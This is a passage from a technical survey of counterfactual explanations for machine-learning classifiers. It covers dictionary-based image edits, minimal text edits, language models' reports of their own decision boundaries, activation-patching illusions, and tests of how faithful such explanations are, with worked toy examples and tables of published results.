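For the second step, DiDAE approximates the classifier by a linear function P(z) = w·z + b. Moving z along a direction v by −P(z)/(w·v) would reach the boundary exactly. For the toy lender, with the features as directions, this distance is 6/3 = 2 units of income. DiDAE uses it only to check that the edit goes far enough. If the highest income in the validation data is 4 units above the applicant's, DiDAE raises income by 4. If nobody in that data has been in their job more than 4 years longer than the applicant, it discards that direction, because reaching the boundary would take 6. DiDAE's edits therefore show which features can flip the decision when pushed to the edge of the data, and are not minimal changes.

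Since there is no search loop, DiDAE is up to about 2,000 times faster than the slowest gradient methods. It also has no step size or stopping rule that could affect the answer.

Two of the paper's three conditions for fidelity, introduced in the second section, involve realism, so by definition an explanation's fidelity to the model depends partly on the data. The paper notes that nobody can check the conditions directly for images, and uses substitutes such as whether a flip transfers to a separately trained classifier.

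DiDAE's own edits fit poorly with the third condition, which requires the change to be perpendicular to the boundary. If a classifier relies equally on hair colour and sex, the perpendicular direction changes both by the same amount. An edit to hair colour alone has a cosine of only 0.71 with that direction, while the condition requires about 1. The researchers prefer single-feature edits because these are easier to understand, and they criticise rival methods for mixing features by moving perpendicular to the boundary. Their preference seems right for clarity, but the rival methods would do better on the third condition.

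### Railway tracks and freight cars

The paper examines a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars in ImageNet photographs. The researchers ranked the 6,144 directions in a public dictionary by how many edits both flipped the real classifier's prediction and moved the intended feature in the decoded image. A direction associated with the car body ranked first, followed by railway tracks and graffiti. Earlier work had reported graffiti as a shortcut for freight cars, but not railway tracks.

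They then looked at the images before and after each edit. The "tracks" direction turned out to correspond to a central view down a receding track, often with no car in it, and the classifier labelled such empty tracks as freight cars. This shows that the classifier is sensitive to that kind of scene, but it is weaker evidence that tracks mislead it about real cars, because a classifier with two classes has to assign an empty track to one of them. The researchers also acknowledge that these edits often rearranged the whole scene, so other differences may have contributed to the flips.

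The attempted repair added edited images, with their original labels, to the classifier's training data. Accuracy, averaged over the four combinations of car type and tracks, rose from 96.4% to 97.2%. But on photographs with tracks, the original classifier had misclassified only one of 28 freight cars and one of 17 passenger cars. Correcting the freight car alone would raise the average by 0.9 points, about as much as the whole improvement.

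A planted shortcut is a better test because the right answer is known. The researchers trained a classifier to tell fireboats from lifeboats on photographs in which only the fireboats had water jets. DiDAE ranked the water jet first. Of 444 edits that flipped the linear approximation, 109 also flipped the real classifier after decoding, and 92 of those had moved the intended feature. Another direction, automatically labelled "hertfordshire", flipped the approximation 309 times but passed both checks only 4 times. Running the real classifier on the decoded image therefore filters out many directions that matter only to the approximation. After the repair, accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1% on images without a jet, where a classifier that had relied on jets would be expected to improve.

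However, the researchers had used the dictionary's water-jet direction to choose the training photographs, so the dictionary was certain to contain the shortcut. A shortcut that corresponds to no direction, or only to a combination of many, could be missing from the ranking. In the experiment with faces, the dictionary had only two directions, one for blond hair, which the classifier was supposed to use, and one for sex, the shortcut the researchers had planted. DiDAE therefore did not have to discover either.

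Removing the gradient therefore removes one source of artefacts, but the explanation then depends on the dictionary and decoder. The choice of dictionary can matter even when two dictionaries describe the same images. On a synthetic dataset of coloured squares, a dictionary built from labelled features had separate directions for horizontal and vertical position. A dictionary built without labels covered the same positions but mixed horizontal and vertical movement in each direction, because the variation in the data doesn't determine how to separate them. An edit along one of these mixed directions would move the square diagonally, regardless of the classifier.

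A developer can test whether a finding comes from the dictionary or the decoder in the same way as one tests for a search artefact, by changing only that component and keeping the classifier and the image fixed. If tracks still change the classifier's prediction with a dictionary from another source and a separately trained decoder, the finding is probably about the classifier. A more direct test would be to photograph or edit freight and passenger cars with and without tracks, keeping everything else the same, because the classifier's predictions would then not depend on the dictionary or the decoder.

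## Minimal edits to text and to a language model's activations

A search can raise an applicant's income in small steps, but it can't move the word "dull" a small step towards "lively", because a language model accepts only the words in its vocabulary. The model does turn each word into a vector, a list of numbers, and its output score has a gradient with respect to those numbers. If g is the gradient and e and e' are the vectors of the old and new words, swapping the words should change the score by about g·(e' − e).

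This estimate is reliable only for small steps, and two words' vectors can be far apart. Suppose each word's vector is a single number e, the score is e² − 2, and the current word has e = 0.5 and so a score of −1.75. The gradient there is 1. For a replacement with e = 1, the estimated change in score is +0.5 and the actual change is +0.75, which isn't enough to flip the decision. For one with e = −2, the estimated change is −2.5, but the actual change is +3.75, which flips it. A search program can therefore use gradients only to choose which swaps to try, and has to run the model to find out what each one does. It can't try them all, because with a vocabulary of 50,000, a review of 230 words has 11.5 million one-word replacements and about 66 trillion two-word ones.

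"Smallest" also needs a new definition. The usual choice is edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. Changing "good" to "bad" or to "not good" takes one edit if the units are words, but if they are characters, "bad" takes three edits and "not good" takes four. A distance based on meaning could give yet another order.

### Masking words and refilling them

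Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, divide the work between two networks. One is the classifier they want to explain. The other is an editor, a language model that they first train to fill gaps in a text so that the result fits a given label. To explain a decision, their program then:

1. ranks the words by the size of the classifier's gradient at each word, and masks some share of the highest-ranked ones;
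2. puts the target label in front of the masked text and has the editor write 15 versions;
3. runs the classifier on each version;
4. repeats this for different shares between 0% and 55%, using repeated halving to find a small share that still flips the decision;
5. if nothing flips it, keeps the three most promising versions and edits them again, for up to three rounds.

The gradient determines where to edit, and the editor writes the replacement text. Like the generators in the last section, the editor keeps the result fluent but adds its own patterns.

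On film reviews from the IMDB dataset, the edits flipped every decision and changed 17.3% of the words on average. Ross and colleagues also tried weaker versions of the search with the same classifier and the same distance:

| Search | Decisions flipped | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 17.3% |
| Editor trained on randomly masked words | 100% | 25.7% |
| Editor without this training | 99.5% | 36.0% |

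The edits in the last row are twice as long as those in the first, although nearly all of them are valid.

The full method also has search error. For 76 reviews, Ross and colleagues had human-written edits that also flipped the classifier's decision. The human edits changed 14.9% of the words and the program's changed 17.9%, so the program's edits were on average at least 20% longer than necessary. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that their edits aren't strictly minimal, because part of an edit may be enough to flip the decision. The program also changed only 30% of the words that people had changed. This low overlap is weaker evidence of a fault, because the people were trying to reverse the review's real sentiment, not the classifier's output.

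Some of the edits are as short as possible. In one glowing review, the program changed only "7/10" to "4/10", and the classifier switched to "negative". A valid edit must change at least one word, so no smaller edit exists, although others may be equally small. In 902 edits that changed at most 5% of the words, Ross and colleagues found that ratings were among the words the program replaced or inserted unusually often. The classifier had evidently learned to rely on the score at the end of a review.

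Later methods often rely more on a general-purpose language model. *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (2025) keeps the masking but prompts a model to fill the gaps so that the sentiment changes, instead of training an editor. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which rewrites student work so that it would earn a different score, steers the random noise a language model uses when it picks words. Two of the methods it is compared with use only prompts, one of which includes an instruction to make a minimal edit. *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) also relies on a prompt, whose example turns "I love this movie" into "I dislike this movie". The prompt specifies a change in the sentence's sentiment, which is not the same as a change in a classifier's decision.

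### Asking the model for its own boundary

If a language model made the decision, one can ask it what would have changed its answer. The explanation is then the model's own report, not the output of an optimiser. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) compared such reports with the model's actual decisions on three tasks with few enough possible inputs to enumerate. In one, the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 from their age (80 possible values) and education (24 levels). In the other two, which have four features each, it predicts whether a house costs more than $1.5 million and whether a patient has heart disease.

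Mayne and colleagues asked each of seven models for a prediction on every combination of features, 1,920 of them for income. This gave them each model's complete decision boundary, so they could look up the nearest input with the other answer. They then asked the model to revise each input so that its answer would change. In a second version of the request, they asked for the smallest such revision and explained how they would measure its size.

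Distance is the change in each feature divided by that feature's range, averaged over the features. Excess distance is the distance to the model's proposal minus the distance to the nearest input that flips the answer. This is search error calculated for a model's report. Suppose a house has 5,000 square feet, three bedrooms, two bathrooms and two floors, and the smallest change that flips the answer is another 1,000 square feet. That change has a distance of 0.026. If the model instead proposes the largest house in the dataset, the distance is 0.590 and the excess is 0.564. When the request was for a price above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 proposed that largest house in 46% of cases.

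These are the averages over the seven models:

| Task | Request | Valid | Excess distance, valid answers | Exactly minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | any change | 97.1% | 0.13 | 8.5% |
| Income | smallest change | 36.3% | 0.02 | 18.1% |
| House prices | any change | 95.6% | 0.36 | 0.04% |
| House prices | smallest change | 19.6% | 0.03 | 12.4% |
| Heart disease | any change | 97.9% | 0.36 | 0.1% |
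| Heart disease | smallest change | 27.1% | 0.02 | 14.4% |

Across all three tasks, the models named an exactly minimal change 2.9% of the time when free to propose any change and 14.9% when asked for the smallest one. Their free proposals went far past the boundary, but their attempts at the smallest change usually stopped short of it. Stopping short is worse for an applicant, who would act on the advice and be refused again.

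The excess distances in the "smallest change" rows are low partly because they cover only valid answers, and a small edit is valid mainly when the input was already close to the boundary. Even so, between half and two thirds of the valid answers in those rows were exactly minimal.

Mayne and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. Rewording the request in 20 ways made little difference for the model they tested. The boundary was also stable enough to describe, since 91.4% of one model's invalid answers stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the income question. Poor arithmetic may have held back some models, which picked the closest of four houses only 58% to 72% of the time, but o3 always picked correctly and its answers were still valid in only 32% to 50% of cases. In 30 written reasoning traces from a DeepSeek model, the researchers found no attempt to predict its own answer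 to the revised data, and the model reasoned as if the boundary belonged to another system. Instructing it to make such predictions raised the share of valid answers on house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

A program with access to the model doesn't need this kind of self-knowledge, because it can run the model on each candidate. It could start from the answers to the first request, which are nearly always valid, and remove much of the excess by moving each one back towards the original, as Leofante and Potyka's program does with training examples.

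### Newer evidence on self-reports

Mayne and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters to edit film reviews and short descriptions so that the model's own classification would change. The share of edits that worked rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. The smallest model altered about half of each review but changed its own classification only 3% of the time, while the largest succeeded 94% of the time.

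But these models belong to the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, which are no newer than those in the earlier study, and nobody knows the smallest edit for free text. The results also show signs of the same trade-off. When Kalyvas and colleagues had models list the decisive words and then edit only those, the three largest Qwen models made smaller edits on both tasks, but fewer of the edits were valid. For the 72-billion-parameter model on film reviews, the edits shrank from 22% of the text to 11%, and validity fell from 94% to 83%. The trade-off isn't universal, since the largest Llama model made smaller edits and more of them were valid.

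In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) gave six models, including some newer ones, 150 medical exam questions and asked for the smallest realistic change to each case that would make a specified different answer correct. Only 228 of the 900 attempts succeeded. The best model succeeded 63% of the time, although it answered 87% of the original questions correctly. This test is harder because the change had to lead to one particular answer and an automated judge had to rate it plausible and limited in scope. The test also doesn't measure minimality. In one success, a model doubled a patient's weight from 50 kg to 100 kg to double the dose of a drug, and no one checked whether a smaller increase would have changed its choice among the listed doses.

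*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that models' explanations of themselves help to predict their behaviour. It tests predictions on real records that differ from the original in a few features. Its conclusion is compatible with Mayne and colleagues' findings, because knowing that a model gives weight to education helps to predict its answers about many people, even if the model can't identify the level of education at which its answer would switch.

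### A direction that opens an unused pathway

Researchers can also use gradient search to look for changes to a network's activations, the numbers it computes between its input and its output. They want to know which activations carry a given piece of information. In activation patching, they run the model on one input, save some activations, and insert them while the model processes a second input. If the output changes as though the second input had contained the information from the first, those activations seem to carry it.

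The information may lie along a direction, a weighted combination of many activations. Researchers then replace only the part of the activations that lies along a vector v of length 1:

patched h = h + (v·h' − v·h)v

Here h' comes from the first input and h from the second. Distributed alignment search finds v by gradient descent, which avoids testing a vast number of candidates one by one (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025).

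Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a search can succeed by using a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Their example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden activations:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The real pathway is h₃. The first activation varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant.

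If we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, replacing h₁ alone gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. Replacing h₂ alone changes nothing, since it is 0 in both runs. But patching along a direction v that combines the two equally, (1, 1, 0)/√2, does change the output. The two runs differ by 4/√2 along v, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0). The activations become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. The difference between the runs along v comes entirely from h₁, which is disconnected from the output, but the patch changes the output through h₂, which is normally dormant. h₃ stays the same. A researcher who saw only the output would conclude that the network carries x along v.

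Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. In their task, Mary and John go to a store, John gives something to someone, and the model should continue with "Mary". The model uses the order in which the two names first appear. Earlier work had found that one layer contributes little to this task, and the researchers searched that layer for a direction that carries the order. Patching along the direction they found removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name. When they took out the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output, the figure fell to 13.5%. Patching the entire layer slightly strengthened the preference.

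They also searched the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Patching along the direction they found there reversed the preference on average, both before and after a similar removal. They recommend searching in such bottlenecks, where information can't bypass the patch.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They first apply the removal test to h₃, the pathway everyone agrees is real. The part of the h₃ direction that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along it raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct answer.

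The direction gives 1.8 at its reduced length and 5 when rescaled to length 1. The test doesn't work in this network either way, because the combination of h₁ and h₂ does at least as well as the real pathway, giving 2.6 without rescaling and 5 with it. This happens because the network has only one output, so whatever remains after the removal always points the same way. The GPT-2 layer outputs 768 numbers, which makes the test more informative there.

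Wu and colleagues' other objections concern the experiments. The patch in GPT-2 changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to such a task, so one responsible for nearly half the effect still matters. In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues had changed a model's recall of facts, such as the city the Eiffel Tower is in, using a direction fitted to and tested on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that this direction may not work for any other facts. That objection seems right, but it doesn't apply to the experiment with names, where the testing used new names and sentences.

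The deeper disagreement is about what counts as a network's real pathway. Makelov and colleagues concede that the combination of h₁ and h₂ can take that role if the three hidden activations are described with different axes, but they argue that in GPT-2 this would mean mixing activations from components that do different jobs. They also found an even stronger direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, which is hard to explain if the direction reflects something the layer had learned.

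### Fitting almost any account

The search becomes less informative still when it can use curved transformations instead of straight directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, study claims that a network carries out a particular algorithm. To support such a claim, researchers look for a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's intermediate values, such that changing either one has the same effect on the output. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, one exists for any algorithm and any network that meet these conditions:

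- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can;
- no layer loses information about the input;
- every layer can still lead to every output;
- the network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's steps;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, this is because the activations still identify the input. A complicated enough map can compute the algorithm's output from them and then set the activations to values that produce that output, so the network only has to pass the information along.

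The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can find such a map from limited data, but Sutter and colleagues often did. On the task with names, gradient descent found maps that matched the algorithm's predictions perfectly on new examples, even for untrained language models with random weights. Linear maps came close only for the trained model. The method failed for one algorithm in a simpler task, which they attribute to the map still not being flexible enough.

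Restricting the search to linear maps avoids the problem, but the conclusion then assumes that networks store information linearly. In the simpler task, linear maps suggested that certain values were hard to find in the last layer, while nonlinear maps found them equally well in every layer. The result therefore depends on the choice of map, much as results for changes to an input depend on the choice of distance.

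### Compared with changes to the input

In both settings, the search guarantees only that the output changes. It can change the output through something the model is sensitive to but never uses on ordinary inputs. The dormant activation is much like the toy lender's reference code, which was 0 for every applicant.

The problem Sutter and colleagues describe mostly doesn't carry over to minimal-change explanations. Features such as income and savings are defined before the search begins, so the search can't redefine them to suit its answer. A generator or dictionary gives the search some of that freedom, but a user can still run the original model on the finished input. A patch, unlike a minimal-change explanation, is meant to reveal the steps between input and output. Distributed alignment search doesn't look for the smallest change either, so researchers can't measure its error against a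 nearest point found by an exact solver. They need other evidence, such as tests on networks in which they have planted a known pathway.

An edited review or loan application is also an input the model could receive. For example, an applicant who entered 0.2 as the reference code would get the loan. But no input to the copying network produces the patched activations (3, 2, 1), because the first and third activations are always equal and the second, h₂, is always 0.

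## Tests of faithfulness and what each can show

Suppose a program alters a brain scan until a classifier that found no tumour reports one. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, point out that it can be hard to tell whether such a scan reflects the classifier's decision boundary, what an image generator has learned, or artefacts of the optimisation. Researchers have devised several tests that could help. Each varies one thing and holds the rest fixed, so what a failure means depends on what the test varies.

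### Rerunning the model

The quickest test is to run the model on the changed input and check which class it predicts. DFKI, a German AI research centre, lists this test in an online catalogue. Most papers report the fraction of changed inputs that pass, while some report the model's confidence in the new class.

This establishes only validity. A rise of 10 units in income gets the toy lender's applicant approved, although 2 would have been enough. The model's confidence can even be higher for the worse answer. If the score is the log-odds of approval, a rise of 2.1 units gives a probability of 57%, while a rise of 10 gives almost 100%.

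A stricter version restores changed features to their original values and reruns the model. *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) scores explanations this way, counting an edit as necessary if the decision no longer flips without it. Restoring one feature at a time can miss unnecessary changes. Suppose a model approves anyone who ticks an odd number of three boxes, and an applicant ticked none. The explanation "tick all three" passes the test because removing any one tick leaves two, which the model rejects, even though a single tick would have been enough. Restoring every combination of features would reveal this, but it takes about a thousand runs when ten features have changed.

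Benchmarks usually add other scores. *CEL* (2026), a library and benchmark, measures validity, distance from the original, the fraction of features changed, and how well the changed input fits the data. None of these scores compares an explanation with the nearest boundary point, so a shorter average distance shows only that one method found smaller changes than another. Stefanowski finds no clear guidelines for choosing measures beyond validity, and notes that many methods include particular measures in the objective they minimise.

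Some measures also conflict with nearness. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) includes "completeness", the share of the model's feature importance that falls on the changed features. If importance is proportional to weight, the toy lender's smallest L1 change scores 50%, because it changes only income, which has 3 of the 6 points of weight. Changing all three features scores 100%. In *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021) argue that some common measures have the opposite problem and reward tiny changes that resemble adversarial examples. Rewarding such changes is a flaw if the explanation should show what the target class looks like, but not if it should show the smallest change that flips the decision.

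### Repeating the search

To test for search artefacts, one keeps the model, the input and the objective fixed and varies the starting point, step size and random seed. The results should include both the spread of sizes and the overlap between the features that different runs change. Here are four invented runs for the toy lender's applicant, all valid:

| Run | Change | L1 size |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | income +2.02 | 2.02 |
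| Noisy starting point | income +1.40, savings +0.90 | 2.30 |
| Larger steps | income +2.30 | 2.30 |
| Another seed | savings +3.00 | 3.00 |

The largest change is 49% larger than the smallest. Since all four runs minimise the same distance, the last three have search errors of at least 0.28, 0.28 and 0.98 units.

The overlap between two runs is the number of features that both change divided by the number that either changes. The six pairs of runs score 0.5, 1, 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, an average of 0.42. This doesn't mean that income and savings are tied, because the run that changed only savings was far from the best. Testing for ties requires recalculating the overlap using only runs whose changes are close to the smallest in size, which here leaves a single run.

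Bender and colleagues in effect ran a restart test on images, though for another purpose. They generated two changed images per photograph and compared the changes across 40 facial attributes. Three of the methods they tested, ACE, DiME and FastDiME, vary their results only through randomness in the search. For a classifier of blond hair, the average cosine similarity between the two changes was 0.53 for ACE, 0.48 for DiME and 0.61 for FastDiME. Bender and colleagues treat low similarity as a merit, because varied explanations can reveal more of what a classifier uses. But low similarity also means that the seed affects which attributes change. This variety is informative if both changes are equally small but is partly search error if one is much larger, and the similarity scores don't distinguish these cases.

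Restarts can also agree perfectly on the wrong answer. In the one-feature ReLU model from earlier, the nearest boundary point is at −1, but any search that starts above −0.5 ends at 3. If each search starts from the input at 0 plus noise with standard deviation 0.1, only about 3 in 10 million starting points fall below −0.5. A thousand restarts would almost certainly all end at 3, three times as far from the input as the nearest boundary point.

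A program with no random element passes any test that varies only the seed. Given a new scan, for example, Kelly and colleagues' method finds the most similar scan that the classifier labels as diseased and identifies the pixels that were enough for that label. It then moves the pixels in a small rectangle of the new scan towards the values of those pixels, in growing steps. If the decision doesn't flip, it tries a larger rectangle, and it stops as soon as the decision flips. The result is reproducible, but it could change with a different set of reference scans or rectangles, so a tester should vary those.

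### Comparing with a proven answer

An exact solver or a complete enumeration can test directly whether a search has found the smallest change. Carlini and colleagues used a verifier for this, and Mayne and colleagues listed every possible input. Even a solver that runs out of time can limit how large the search error could be. If a search returns a change of 2.2 units and the solver has ruled out anything below 1.9, the returned change is at most 0.3 units, or about 16%, larger than the smallest one.

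Enumeration can give a wrong minimum if it treats a continuous feature as a list of separate values. If a program checks the toy lender's features in steps of 0.3 units, the smallest valid change it finds has an L1 size of 2.1. A gradient search that finds a change of size 2.02 would then seem to have found one smaller than the minimum.

The comparison also does not test the choice of distance. A solver would confirm that changing the toy lender's unused reference code is the smallest change under L1, but would not show that the code had never helped the lender tell applicants apart.

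### Planting a shortcut

Researchers can also test dependence by training a model on data with a known shortcut and checking whether explanations reveal it. Bender and colleagues used a synthetic dataset called Square, in which each image shows a small square on a plain background. The task is to classify the square's brightness, but in the training data the background's brightness nearly always matches the class. The background covers more pixels, so the network learns to use it instead.

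They measured how often explanations changed the background and divided this by how often the classifier followed the background rather than the square. A score of 100% means that the two rates match. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, a 2026 paper from the same group, repeated the comparison four times, retraining the classifier each time:

| Method | Images flipped, 2025 | Score, 2025 | Score, 2026 (mean ± standard deviation) |
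|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 31.9% | 0% | 32% ± 32 |
| FastDiME | 24.0% | 7% | 55% ± 44 |
| ACE | 3.4% | 37% | 0% ± 0 |
| SCE | 100% | 104% | 82% ± 6 |

SCE, Bender and colleagues' own method, did well both times, but the ranking of the other three changed, and the results for DiME and FastDiME varied widely between runs. The 2026 score also penalises changing the background too often, but a penalty can't explain why the low scores rose. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which the shortcut is the hospital a sample came from, ACE's score rose from 13% to 94%, although the later paper used a different network to measure the changes. A test with one planted shortcut in one trained model is therefore weak evidence about an explanation method.

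The 2026 paper also includes a harder search problem. Each image contains about four of 1,000 possible three-digit numbers. The class depends on whether 128 is present, and 713 is the planted shortcut. DiDAE, the paper's method, ranked the directions for 128 and 713 as the top two of roughly 1,000 in its dictionary, and every other direction scored zero.

A model trained on data that contains a shortcut may not rely on it. Before the researchers filtered their photographs of fireboats and lifeboats, a classifier was at least 99.6% accurate on held-out images, which left almost no errors to correct even though water jets were a documented shortcut. Their hair classifier learned to use both hair colour and sex, so changing only one of them flipped its decision about half the time. Testers therefore need to confirm that the model follows the shortcut on inputs where the shortcut and the correct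 label conflict.

Even a perfect solver can fail this test. Suppose the toy lender's training data favoured customers of one mobile network, and the model learned the shortcut of adding 2.5 points for them. Switching network counts as a change of 1 unit. Income adds 3 points per unit, so raising income is always the smaller change under L1. Every refused applicant's explanation would be correct about the smallest change, but none would mention the network, even though switching to it would be enough for anyone no more than 2.5 points short.

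### Randomising the weights

An explanation that reflects what a model has learned should change when random numbers replace the model's weights. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) for methods that highlight the important parts of an image. They randomised the weights all at once, progressively through the network, or in a single layer, and compared the explanations before and after. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, classifies this as a fidelity test.

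A search that misses the smallest change can still easily pass the randomisation test. With the step size of 0.1 from earlier, a search that stops at the first valid point raises the applicant's income by 3.6 units instead of 2. The 3.6 depends on the model's weights, so it would change if the weights changed. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) describes passing as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. It also recommends randomising several times, since two explanations can be similar by accident.

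"Necessary" may be too strong as well. Under L∞, the toy lender's smallest change moves every feature by the same amount, whatever the weights are, as long as none is zero. A test that compares only which features change would reject this answer, although it is provably correct. Comparing the directions of change would help, since three random weights all have the same signs as the originals only one time in eight. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) reports a similar problem with Integrated Gradients, a method for scoring feature importance that passes only when testers include the signs of the scores. The paper also cites evidence that the same method can pass on one task and fail on another.

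Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, applied the idea to minimal-change explanations. They used a diffusion model to try to change photographs from one class to a related one, such as cheetah to leopard, for six trained classifiers and one with random weights. The search reached the target class 84% to 99% of the time for five of the trained classifiers, 45% of the time for the sixth, and never for the random one.

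The diffusion model evidently couldn't flip a classifier without useful gradients. But a random network may assign almost every image to the same few classes, and then no search would succeed. Checking whether the images still came to look like leopards would be more informative. The method also takes gradients from a second, robust classifier to make its changes more meaningful, so a leopard could come from that classifier or from the diffusion model. Väth and colleagues define a suitable measure, the share of images that a committee of other classifiers assigns to the target class. If that share were high for the random network, the realism of the explanations would depend little on the model they were meant to explain.

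### Flipping a retrained copy

Testing a change on retrained copies of a model can show whether the change relies on quirks of one network's weights or on patterns in the data, as with Nakkiran's noise.

Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, tested whether counterfactual explanations survive retraining on six tabular datasets. For each dataset, they trained a base network and explained its decisions with several methods. They then trained 100 networks that differed from the base only in the random seed, and another 100 with the same seed but one training example left out of each. The invalidation rate is how often a retrained network disagrees with the base network about the changed input.

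These are the rates with new seeds on two sets of credit records, along with the average L2 size of the changes:

| Method | Size, German credit | Invalidated | Size, HELOC | Invalidated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for smallest L1 | 1.33 | 56% | 0.24 | 43% |
| Search for smallest L2 | 4.49 | 56% | 0.11 | 61% |
| PGD | 1.02 | 61% | 0.32 | 11% |
| Search through an autoencoder | 7.15 | 35% | 1.35 | 15% |
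| Smallest L2, then Stable Neighbor Search | 6.23 | 6% | 1.71 | 0% |

PGD is an attack that searches within a fixed distance of the input, and Black and colleagues increased that distance until the decision flipped. On a seizure dataset, 94% of the explanations found this way failed on the retrained networks. Leaving out a single training example also often made explanations fail, as it did for 41% of those the L1 search found on the German credit dataset.

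The size of a change explained at most 17% of the variation in invalidation rates on one dataset and at most 6% on the other five. Larger changes are not necessarily safer, because in a deep network, moving a point further past one part of the boundary can bring it closer to another.

Black and colleagues therefore propose Stable Neighbor Search, which takes an existing explanation and looks nearby for the point x' that maximises

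∫₀¹ σ(t·x') dt

Here σ is the model's probability for the desired class. The integral averages that probability along the straight line from an input of all zeros to x'. It favours points where the model is confident and its output changes gradually. On HELOC, this reduced the invalidation rate of the L2 explanations from 61% to 0%, but made the changes about 16 times as large, so the explanations that survived retraining were far from minimal.

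Part of the high failure rate arises simply because the smallest changes stop at the boundary. Suppose the toy lender retrains its model, and each new model's score for the changed application differs from the old one by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The smallest change, a rise of 2 units in income, brings the original score to exactly 0, so only half of the new models approve the application. A rise of 2.2 units works for 88% of them, and 2.4 units for 99%. The smallest change could therefore fail on half of the models even if they all use income in much the same way. A fairer test would first extend every explanation slightly past the boundary. The income explanation would then work on most of the new models, but an explanation that relied on a quirk the other models lack would still fail.

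Search error also affects these results. On German credit, the search for the smallest L2 change found changes that averaged 4.49 in L2 size, while PGD's averaged 1.02. Unless the averages cover very different applicants, the L2 search often stopped far from the nearest boundary point. Its 56% invalidation rate is therefore weak evidence of how often the true smallest changes would fail.

### Other kinds of copy

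A copy can have a different design from the original. *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2020) tested explanations on other models with nearly the same error rate, using linear models and random forests on two credit datasets. It compared two methods that look for small changes with one that searches through an autoencoder to stay close to real data. The autoencoder's explanations transferred best in almost every comparison but required larger changes.

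One of the other methods uses integer programming on the linear model, so a poor gradient search can't be why its explanations transferred less often. On HELOC, at most about 14% of any method's explanations transferred from a linear model to a random forest. Two models can therefore be about equally accurate and still differ on most of the changes that would get an applicant approved.

Bender and colleagues train their copy to imitate the original classifier, starting from new random weights. Their non-adversarial rate, NA, is the share of successful flips that also flip the copy. They tested it on a classifier of smiling faces, and again after adding a copyright tag to the photographs that was correlated with smiling:

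| Method | NA without the tag | NA with the tag |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | 98% | 56% |
| DiME | 91% | 12% |
| FastDiME | 78% | 15% |
| SCE | 93% | 100% |

The explanation methods were the same in both columns, so the rate also depends on the classifier and its training data. SCE may have an advantage because it searches on a smoothed imitation of the original classifier, which already favours changes that work on more than one model.

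The rate ignores failed attempts. On the Square images, ACE scored 100% although it had flipped only 3.4% of them. The 2026 paper therefore adds a second rate, the share of all attempted images where a change flips both the original model and the copy. That formula and the one Black and colleagues use are both based only on the changed input, so they count a success even if the copy already gave the unchanged input the new class. A tester should leave those cases out.

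Some benchmarks combine the two models' outputs into one score. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* multiplies the explained model's probability for the new class by a second model's. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.50 give almost the same score as 0.70 and 0.70, although in the first case the second model is undecided. Reporting the two probabilities separately would be clearer.

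### A quirk that belongs to the model

Suppose the toy lender's reference code has a weight of 30 in the deployed model but close to 0 in every retrained copy. Changing the code by 0.2 would get the applicant approved by the deployed model but by none of the copies. The explanation would therefore fail the retraining test, even though it is valid, is the proven smallest change under L1, and correctly identifies an input the deployed model is sensitive to.

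This seems a decisive objection to treating the test as a general measure of faithfulness, as Bender and colleagues do when they equate a higher NA with a more faithful explanation. The test shows which changes the data and training method support, not what the deployed model does. A low rate could still give reason to doubt that an explanation is typical of how the classifier treats a class.

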